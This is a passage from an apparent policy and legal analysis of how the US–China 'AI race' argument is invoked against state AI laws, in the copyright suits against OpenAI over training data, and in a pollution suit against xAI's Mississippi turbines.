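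OpenAI used the race argument again in August 2025. Its announcement of a letter to Newsom asked readers to "imagine how hard it would have been to win the Space Race" if state-by-state rules had tangled up California's aerospace and technology industries. In the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California to avoid duplicating rules that already existed elsewhere. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and it wrote that the code already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. Since OpenAI agreed to those requirements in Europe, it can reasonably object to doing the paperwork twice, but it is in a poor position to argue that the requirements themselves would make the United States lose a race with China.

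SB 53 partly addresses the complaint about duplication. California officials can designate a federal law or standard that is at least as strict to replace the state's own incident-reporting rules. The legislature also overrode any city or county rules on frontier models, so it evidently saw some merit in avoiding a patchwork of rules within California.

### The ten-year moratorium

In spring 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing any AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senate rules require provisions in that kind of bill to concern the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to $500 million in new federal money for states.

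The race argument was central to the campaign. The provision "helps the U.S. beat China in the AI race", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against 50 states "hyper-regulating AI because it has national security implications", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Doug Kelly, who runs the technology-aligned American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune (2025), "We're in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence."

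These statements are much broader than OpenAI's objection to SB 1047. Kwon was writing about a bill on weapons and frontier models, whereas the moratorium would also have covered ordinary commercial uses of AI. However, Cruz's committee wrote that states would keep their traditional consumer-protection laws and any technology-neutral laws on privacy and child safety.

Much of the opposition came from Cruz's own party. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former press secretary to Trump, led a majority of Republican governors in signing a letter against the moratorium, according to PBS News. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied senators. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, called the moratorium "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

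Cruz tried to save the moratorium by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final round of voting, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. Early on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

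That margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz was among the 99 after his deal failed. Supporters kept pushing for preemption after the vote. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington research group, responded that America was "in a global race with countries like China" and should not burden its companies with conflicting state rules, StateScoop reported. By the end of the year, supporters were trying to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

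### Why the president cannot preempt state law alone

Trump's December 2025 order pursued much the same aim without Congress. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, according to The National Law Review. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the task force must challenge a state AI law if it interferes with trade between states in a way the Constitution forbids, if federal regulations already override it, or if it is "otherwise unlawful". Trump justified the order by citing the race with America's adversaries, but none of those grounds requires a court to find that a race exists.

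The order also puts federal broadband money at risk for states with AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the draft statute that Trump requested would not override state laws on some subjects, including child safety, most matters concerning data centres, and a state's own purchase and use of AI.

Trump needs a statute to override state AI laws broadly. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, whereas an executive order is primarily an instruction to federal officials. An order can bind other people if it uses a power that Congress or the Constitution has given the president, and a federal agency can preempt state law by regulation if Congress has authorised it to. But Congress has not given the president a general power to cancel state AI laws.

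If a president lacks the authority to override state AI laws, citing national security does not provide it. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that state courts were not bound by President George W. Bush's memorandum directing them to give effect to a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

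The president has more power to override state law when he has made an agreement with a foreign government. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements that President Clinton had made with European governments. So a president who reached an agreement with China on AI might have a better argument against a conflicting state law than a president who was only racing China.

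The threat to withhold broadband money has a similar weakness. Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, but it has to state them clearly. A state that lost money could argue that Congress never made broadband funds depend on state AI laws. It could add that the Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision that would have tied funding to those laws.

### What challengers argue in court

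The challengers have needed other legal theories, and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has tried several. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a 2024 law that required reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" by AI used for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

The free-speech claim in the Colorado case was that the state would force a developer to change what its model tells people to match the state's view of discrimination. That claim holds only if the First Amendment protects a model's output, or a developer's choices about that output, as speech. Colorado could answer that it was regulating decisions about jobs and loans, and that using a computer to help make those decisions does not turn them into protected speech.

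The equal-protection claim concerned an exception in Colorado's law, which did not count the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination as discrimination. The Justice Department argued that the state was therefore requiring companies to avoid some unequal treatment while permitting other unequal treatment based on race or sex. A court could accept that argument and strike down the exception without ruling on AI safety or China.

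xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business beyond its borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts infer from it that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or place clearly excessive burdens on trade between states. This is the closest that constitutional law comes to the complaint about a patchwork. But the Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, which affected farmers mostly in other states. The Court rejected the argument that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere.

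Colorado repealed its law before a court had ruled on whether it was constitutional, so the case never properly tested these theories. A lawsuit can therefore influence a legislature without producing a precedent, although the repeal alone does not establish how much this suit contributed. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the repealed law.

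xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. It argued that the state was compelling it to speak and taking its trade secrets. A federal district court refused to issue an injunction, and xAI appealed. California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold the refusal, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

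The appeal could matter for SB 53, which also works mainly by making companies publish information. Courts usually give governments more freedom to require factual statements about a product than to dictate opinions. A safety plan falls between the two because it contains both facts about testing and the company's judgement about uncertain risks.

In August 2026, the Justice Department also filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which generates fake nude images of people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). There may be good constitutional objections to the ban, but it is very hard to see how the ban could affect a military contest with China.

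### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

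Unlike the moratorium, the draft would replace the state laws it removed with federal duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The sponsors defined that risk with California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that broke the safety requirements could owe up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office also promised federal standards for whistleblower protection and auditing, so the draft would revive the auditing that California had dropped from SB 53.

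The sponsors' version of the race argument was also milder. Neither Obernolte nor Trahan argued that beating China required leaving AI companies alone. Obernolte said the bill "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted to address the threats that AI itself poses to national security "without smothering American innovation".

According to Trahan's office, the draft would preempt California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on watermarking AI content. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new federal standards. *Roll Call* noted that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

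Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that it would make the federal standard a maximum rather than a minimum, so states could not respond to a new danger Congress had missed. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. The three-year limit partly addresses Carson's objection, though three years is a long time in AI development.

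Injured people's ability to sue could depend on how courts read the word "specifically". Negligence law applies to everyone, so a claim that a company trained a chatbot carelessly should survive. Companies might still argue that a jury verdict about training methods regulates development in practice. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a ban on additional state "requirements" for certain medical devices also barred patients' damages claims. The AI draft is narrower, but expressly preserving injury claims would be safer than relying on a court to notice the difference.

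The exception for use and deployment would also let states keep enforcing many laws. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts under general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The draft would probably not stop those suits, because a law against deceiving customers does not specifically regulate AI development.

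### The case for one national rule

The best argument for a national rule is that one state's limits on training frontier models can affect people in other states. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then offers it across the country. It can switch off a feature in one state, but it cannot realistically train a separate model for each. If California banned a training method, people in Texas would lose any benefits of that method, even though they cannot vote in California. In a one-page summary reported by Government Technology, Cruz's committee objected to letting a single state "set AI rules for the entire country".

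Complying with many laws also costs more than complying with one, even if each is reasonable. If one state had adopted SB 1047 and another SB 53, then after an incident, a developer would have to apply two definitions of a reportable event, meet a 72-hour deadline in the first state and a 15-day deadline in the second, and send different information to different officials. Developers can often comply by following the stricter law everywhere, but not if the laws conflict, for example if one state requires them to adjust a model's answers to prevent discrimination and another forbids the adjustment.

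These costs fall hardest on small companies, because a firm with ten employees needs much the same legal advice as a firm with ten thousand. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told Cruz's committee that complying with a patchwork on a "paper-thin budget" had become a complete barrier to entry. If that is right, a patchwork protects the largest AI companies from new competitors, and a country in a technological race should want more competition among its own companies.

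Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, conceded that companies had found the patchwork of state privacy laws "manageable", but he told a conference held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that a patchwork of state rules for frontier AI would be "really damaging". OpenAI has since argued that federal experts have access to classified systems and can work closely with its teams, whereas states would in effect be making national-security decisions for the whole country.

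These points make a good case for national rules on how companies train frontier models, but a weaker one that state laws are causing the United States to lose the AI race. None of the supporting statements that Cruz's committee collected includes a figure for the cost of compliance or for how long it would delay a frontier model. The count of 1,000 pending proposals also overstates how many new laws companies are likely to face, since legislatures reject most of the bills they consider.

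The complaint about start-ups hardly applies to SB 53, because most of the law's duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Small businesses are more likely to struggle with laws on the use of AI in hiring, lending or customer service. These laws have the weakest connection to military power, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would leave many of them in place. The patchwork of state laws therefore probably costs businesses the most in areas where the race argument is weakest.

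### Objections from Heritage and from federalism

Some conservatives accept that the United States is in an AI race but think preemption could make it lose. Autumn Dorsey, a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made this case in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025), a few days after Trump signed his order. She argued that the United States has to persuade people to adopt AI, whereas China can compel them. She cited surveys in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI products were more beneficial than harmful. In another survey, about three-quarters of people said they would trust AI more if there were safeguards such as adequate regulation. Dorsey concluded that removing state protections would undermine trust and so slow adoption.

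Dorsey wants Congress to pass federal standards before preempting the state laws that conflict with them. In the meantime, she argues, states are responding to harm that has already happened, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm and generating sexual content for minors.

Her evidence about trust doesn't fully support her recommendation. People who tell a survey that regulation would reassure them may not use AI more after a regulation passes, and most of them could not name their state's AI laws. Her explanation also doesn't fit the Chinese figure well, because a government order to use a product wouldn't explain why 83% of people think well of it. These doubts don't affect the point about sequence. If Congress removes a state's protection now and promises a federal one later, people have neither in the meantime, and companies already free of the state law have less reason to help Congress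 pass the federal one.

In *Techno-Federalism*, published in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, judicial law clerk Jason Jia-Xi Wu argues that authority over AI is fragmented in both China and the United States. He questions the assumption that a unified China is racing a fragmented America. China is more centralised, but its local governments have been pivotal in carrying out and experimenting with AI policies. American states already supply the contract, property and injury law that governs AI products. If China's leaders see value in local experiments, variation among American states is not obviously a handicap.

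The argument for letting states experiment is that nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If one state requires audits and another requires only disclosure, Congress can compare the results before it chooses a national rule. The ten-year moratorium would have stopped these experiments if Congress had passed it.

Wu begins by quoting Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition is hard to meet for frontier models, because a California rule on training affects users everywhere, and if the rule is too weak, a dangerous model will spread beyond California. Brandeis's reasoning fits laws on the local use of AI much better.

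The comparison with China also has a limit. Wu quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann, who observed that Chinese leaders keep ultimate control over which local experiments spread. This is closer to the sequence Dorsey recommends, in which states experiment first and the national government later adopts a standard, than to a permanent patchwork of state laws. Wu also warns that technology companies exploit differences between jurisdictions, so local variation can weaken regulation as well as improve it.

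### After the November 2026 elections

Congress has still not preempted state AI laws. SB 53 remains law, and Trump's order and its task force remain in place. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the Justice Department created a separate task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The department is therefore enforcing the law against AI misuse while helping a developer challenge state restrictions.

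Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Londono, who prefers lighter regulation, thinks the threat of a veto leaves room for a modest law.

Some state officials support a national law. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). A Senate draft from the same month includes a duty of care. The main disagreement is whether federal standards should be a minimum that states can exceed or should replace state law. Trump has asked for preemption and could veto a bill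 without it, while Democrats in the new Congress could refuse to pass a bill that overrides the states and gives people little in return.

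## The copyright suits against OpenAI

An AI company that wants to train models on books without paying for them needs a judge to accept its fair use defence. It does not need Congress to override state law, because copyright is already federal. OpenAI and the Justice Department have both argued that American security depends on courts accepting the fair use defence.

### The claims and the four factors

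The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that about a dozen similar cases came before one federal judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, in April 2025.

The authors accuse OpenAI of several separate acts. According to the Authors Guild's *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* (2026), OpenAI began downloading books from Library Genesis, a pirate site, in 2018 and then made more copies while training its models. The authors also allege that OpenAI distributed the books unlawfully, though most of the details are redacted in the public version of their brief. OpenAI needs a separate defence for each act, so Stein could find that the training was fair use and still hold the company liable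 for the downloads.

The *Times* argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its articles on a large scale to build commercial substitutes for them, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect the facts in a news report and cites studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper.

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft denies copying the authors' books. They have to prove that it was fair use under the four factors in the statute:

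1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial copying counts against the copier. Copying that is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a further purpose, counts in its favour.
2. The nature of the original work. A novel gets more protection than a table of prices.
3. How much of the work the defendant copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The second and third factors appear to weigh against OpenAI because it copied entire books, many of them novels, so most of the argument is about the first and fourth. On the fourth, the authors say that OpenAI did not buy the books, did not pay for a licence to train on them, and built models that let anyone produce competing books in minutes. The last of these harms, which lawyers call "market dilution", is the most controversial because a new book can compete with an old one without copying any of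 its sentences.

### Where national security could fit

None of the four fair use factors refers to national security. The statute allows judges to consider other matters, but they usually keep their analysis within the four.

The AI race argument has its best opening in the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the market for the original work. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy part of a programming system for its Android phones, and said courts should weigh the public benefits of copying against the money the copyright owner loses. But the Court also asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with the creation of new expression. A better missile-defence system does not have that connection, unlike a program that helps people write.

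Law professor Edward Lee would give the national interest more weight. Lee (2025) told a Senate committee in July 2025 that fair use analysis should include the United States' interest in AI innovation as it competes with China. His article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* starts from the Constitution, which lets Congress grant exclusive rights to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Lee argues that judges should weigh both technology and creative work because both serve the national interest. But "useful Arts" traditionally refers to inventions, which patents protect, while copyright promotes "Science" in its old sense of knowledge. Even if Lee is right about progress, that is different from military advantage.

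National security would matter more if OpenAI lost and Stein had to choose a remedy. The *Times* asked the court in its original complaint to order the destruction of models that contain its work. Stein could deny that request on national-security grounds and still award damages.

### What OpenAI told the White House

OpenAI made its security argument about copyright in the March 2025 letter that also asked for protection from state laws. Lehane (2025) wrote that applying fair use to AI training was "a matter of national security" as well as competitiveness. He warned that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data while American companies had no fair use access, "the race for AI is effectively over."

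He used "copyright arbitrage" to mean the advantage China would gain if its developers ignored foreign copyright laws. He argued that a country that restricted its own developers would therefore weaken them while doing little for authors. He objected for similar reasons to the European Union's rules, which let copyright owners opt out of having their work copied for data mining.

The point about enforcement has some merit, since an American court cannot easily make a laboratory in Hangzhou pay an American novelist. But Lehane's prediction that America would lose the race assumes that companies without a fair use defence would have no data to train on. They could still buy licences, use text whose copyright has expired, or train on material that its owners have released for free use. Lehane needed to show that these alternatives are too expensive or too slow, and he gave no figures for either.

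European law also partly answers the claim that copyright rules bind only domestic companies. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, notes that the EU's AI Act applies its copyright obligations to any company selling a model in the EU, wherever the training took place. A Chinese company that wants European customers must therefore comply too. But the obligations would not apply to a model that China's army trained for itself, which is the case that matters most to the military version of the race argument.

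Lehane also asked the government to monitor "ongoing litigation" and to weigh in where principles favourable to innovation were at risk. The government weighed in almost 18 months later, though the letter may not have prompted this, since the administration had its own reasons to support AI companies.

### The government's copyright argument

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in Stein's court on 1 September 2026. It was apparently the government's first brief in any of the suits over AI training, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The department did not ask to become a party, although it has sought to do so in a pollution suit against xAI. Its statement addressed only the use of works in training, not how a company acquires and stores them.

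The department first argued that training is highly transformative. A newspaper article informs a reader, whereas a model converts the article into numbers and learns from it how words, grammar and facts relate to one another. The department compared this with two cases in which copying made a new technical function possible, *Google v. Oracle* and a 2015 ruling that let Google scan millions of whole books to make them searchable.

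The department also distinguished training from outputs. The law firm Revera's analysis, *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case, Warns AI Training Restrictions Threaten*, explains that the government relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court examined each use of a work separately. If ChatGPT reproduces an article, the newspaper can sue over that answer, but in the government's view, the possibility of such an answer does not make the earlier training unlawful.

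The authors think this separation is artificial because OpenAI trains models to sell what they produce. They say it copied books to develop a product designed to generate competing work. Their brief quotes an OpenAI employee in charge of improving the models' writing, who posted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books in George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*. Martin was already suing the company. The authors also rely on *Warhol* themselves, arguing that if judges must examine each use separately, a later lawful purpose cannot excuse downloading a book from a pirate site.

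Third, the department objected to the theory of market dilution. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm. He nevertheless suggested that training on copyrighted books would usually be illegal, because the resulting models could flood the market with competing works. Government lawyers called this theory "deeply flawed". IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) recounts their example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. They argued that under Chhabria's reasoning, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever her own work competed with his.

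The example is a good argument against a general rule that learning from a book creates a debt to its author, but it is weaker on scale, which was Chhabria's main concern. Didion could write only so many books, and no publisher could produce a million writers like her. Authors Alliance, a group of writers that supports fair use, responds to the concern about scale by warning that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). If courts accept the dilution argument because AI works at scale, a publisher might later use the same rule against a prolific human imitator.

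The government is also divided. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office found that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought fair use unlikely where a company copied from pirate sources to generate competing work and could reasonably have bought a licence, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. The Justice Department told Stein that this view deserved no deference. President Trump had tried to dismiss the head of the office soon after the report appeared, but she remains in her post while she challenges her removal in court.

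### The government's security argument

The government's security argument follows the first three steps of the race argument. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the government as saying, "Effective integration of AI will be critical for U.S. national security capabilities". The government argued that making companies pay for licences would put them at a disadvantage, and that rules that hold back American AI would "give a competitive advantage to foreign adversaries who are not so encumbered."

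Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief Urging Court to Find AI* that the department, in a footnote, took "no position" on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible. This leaves the size of the disadvantage unclear. The omission is awkward because the security argument depends on licences being expensive or impractical; if they are cheap and easy to arrange, they will hardly decide a military contest.

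Another problem with the department's argument comes from its warning that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, which would give them an oligopoly. This is a reasonable concern about start-ups, but the largest companies train most of the frontier models, and they can keep training if they can afford the licences. A licensing requirement might then make the American industry less competitive and less inventive over time without stopping the work most relevant to defence.

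If the government needed particular books for national defence, it could use a more direct law, section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code. Under it, when a company infringes a copyright while acting for the government and with its consent, the owner can sue only the United States for compensation, and the company can continue. Revera notes that the department expressly did not claim that OpenAI's copying fell under this law. By contrast, a finding of fair use leaves the authors with no payment for the training, whoever benefits from it.

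### Whether the legal argument needs the security argument

The department's copyright conclusion doesn't depend on the security passages. The department discussed the national interest mainly in the first four pages of its 19-page brief, and didn't begin its argument on the first fair-use factor until page 10. Security comes up again under the fourth factor, but national-security officials are just one of the groups the government listed as helped by AI models, along with writers, researchers and journalists.

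The Justice Department had an innocent reason to include the security passages anyway. The statute that allows these filings lets the department attend to "the interests of the United States" in someone else's lawsuit, so it made sense for the department to begin by explaining those interests.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who has defended this kind of copying since 2009, agrees with most of the brief. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, calls the warnings about innovation, competition and security a "policy overlay". He finds the legal argument familiar because courts had already accepted similar reasoning for search engines and plagiarism detectors, which copy whole works without showing them to readers. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, calls the argument about China "pretty weak" and unnecessary in the site's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct,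 But From A DOJ* (2026), although he thinks that training is plainly fair use and finds the point about oligopoly persuasive.

The 2025 California rulings support Sag and Masnick on this. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was fair use and called it "spectacularly" transformative, without relying on competition with China. In *Kadrey*, Meta came closer to the race argument, warning that a ruling against it would harm the public by holding back AI. Chhabria did not believe that such rulings would stop the technology. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions or even trillions of dollars would find a way to pay authors if they really needed the books.

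National security could still affect a close case. Suppose Stein finds training transformative but also finds good evidence that AI-written books are reducing authors' sales. He would then have to weigh that harm against the public benefits, and a judge worried about China might give those benefits extra weight. But the authors' books may contribute very little to the military benefit. The authors say OpenAI valued books because good prose taught its models to write well. Supporters of the race argument could reply that armed forces use general-purpose models, which learn to reason and summarise from the same varied text that teaches them to write. That is plausible, but a court would need evidence of how much worse the military's models would be without the authors' books.

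An appeals court has since shown that training AI on copyrighted work is not automatically fair use. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool for lawyers. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, and its rulings do not bind a judge in New York. The case is also a poor test of the security claim, because national defence does not depend on legal search tools. But the ruling makes it harder to argue that American copyright law permits any copying done for AI.

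### What licences might cost

Publishers deny that they are asking anyone to lose the AI race. Graham James, a spokesman for the *Times*, said that the administration was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies and AI companies simply needed to pay fairly. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief to Stein that "robust" licensing markets for AI training already exist.

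People often cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors as evidence of what training would cost. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. After removing duplicates and books that did not qualify, the parties agreed on a list of 482,460 works. Dividing the money equally gives about $3,100 a book, before lawyers' fees.

Copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim a fixed range of damages without proving any loss. The settlement was near the bottom of that range:

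| | Per book | For 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Anthropic settlement | about $3,100 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the minimum and about 2% of the maximum. The possibility of a far larger award pressured it to settle, as Authors Alliance (2025) pointed out when a judge let the authors sue as a class.

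However, the settlement mostly shows how expensive it is to pirate books instead of buying them. The $3,100 isn't a price for training, because Alsup had already decided that training on the books was fair use. The remaining issue for trial was Anthropic's decision to download pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library. The settlement ended claims over that past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence to train future models. Anthropic had also bought printed books, scanned them and trained on the scans, which Alsup allowed. At $30 a copy, buying all 482,460 books would have cost less than $15 million.

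Actual licences are a better guide. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a deal in which a technology company would pay $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher, to train on it for three years. At that rate, licensing all the books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $2.4 billion. News licences can also be large. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

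These sums are large, but according to the authors' brief, OpenAI is expected to be worth more than $1 trillion at its planned stock-market launch, and Microsoft has invested $13 billion in it. A company of that size could pay $2.4 billion over three years without dropping out of a technological race, but a start-up could not, so the government's point about competition is stronger than its point about China.

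Sag's objection that licensing cannot work for billions of rights is harder to answer. Licensing can work for millions, as it does when radio stations pay a single organisation for the music they play. But training a frontier model takes trillions of words, most of them from web pages, forum posts and other material with no obvious seller, and the agreements that make headlines cover a tiny fraction of this. If Sag is right, a developer that had to license everything would have to leave out a great deal of text, however much money it had.

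Nobody has shown how much capability a frontier model would lose if it were trained without unlicensed books. In 2025 a group led by EleutherAI, a non-profit research organisation, trained a small model on public-domain and openly licensed text. It performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of similar size and training compute. This suggests that a basic model does not need unlicensed books, but small models from 2023 are far less capable than frontier models.

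Damages for past copying may be the largest financial threat to OpenAI. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. Damages would be $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum and about $1.6 trillion at the maximum for wilful infringement, which would bankrupt almost any company. The actual figure would probably be much lower, because the law counts a compilation as one work, and OpenAI could argue that a day's newspaper is a compilation. Still, the race argument is stronger against bankrupting a leading developer over old models than against making it pay for new ones. The authors' suit concerns models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024 and has since surpassed.

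### What the judge has done since

Stein has not ruled on fair use or said publicly what weight, if any, he will give the government's security argument. Sag calls the statement of interest a huge victory for OpenAI but notes that the judge is "free to ignore it."

In October 2026 Stein granted OpenAI's request to remove from the evidence a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI's lawyers had said that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict of interest. According to Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, the study's author denies this, but the authors and publishers suing OpenAI did not oppose the request. They have other evidence of dilution, including research that links AI-generated books to lower sales of books by people.

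On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, not all of which are wholly for or against AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably is not. If Stein took that view, OpenAI could keep training its models but would have to change, or pay for, part of what it sells to the public.

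The two sides have finished their written arguments. In late November the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that the court would next schedule a hearing. Stein could then decide the fair use question himself or send all or part of the case to trial.

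## The pollution suit against xAI

The Justice Department tried to end a pollution suit against xAI in Mississippi, whereas in the copyright suits it only gave a judge its opinion. It supported the attempt with a Pentagon official's statement about how xAI's models are used in war.

### Turbines in Southaven

xAI has a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 2, which powers its chatbot, Grok. Gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, supply the electricity. On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, the oldest and largest civil rights organisation in the United States, brought a citizen suit over the turbines together with its Mississippi branch. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) accuses xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, of installing 27 of them between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

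Getting a permit takes time and money. Before building a large new source of pollution, a company must use modelling to show that the plant will not raise air pollution above national limits, and must install the best available pollution controls. The public can comment on the application. These rules apply to a plant like the one in Southaven if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP says the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and that the plant is therefore probably the largest industrial source of them in greater Memphis.

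Earthjustice, one of two legal groups representing the NAACP, says that in a year the turbines could emit up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Their actual emissions may have been lower. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

The complaint describes several members who live nearby. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple five and a half miles away use their garden less and invite relatives over less often, partly because one of them has been in hospital with breathing problems. These members mostly fear illness and don't say that the turbines have made them ill, but that can still be enough to sue. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted that people suffer a real injury when reasonable fear of pollution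 stops them using a place they used to enjoy.

xAI's main defence is that it asked the state and followed the answer. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no permits, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, recounts. The regulator called them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

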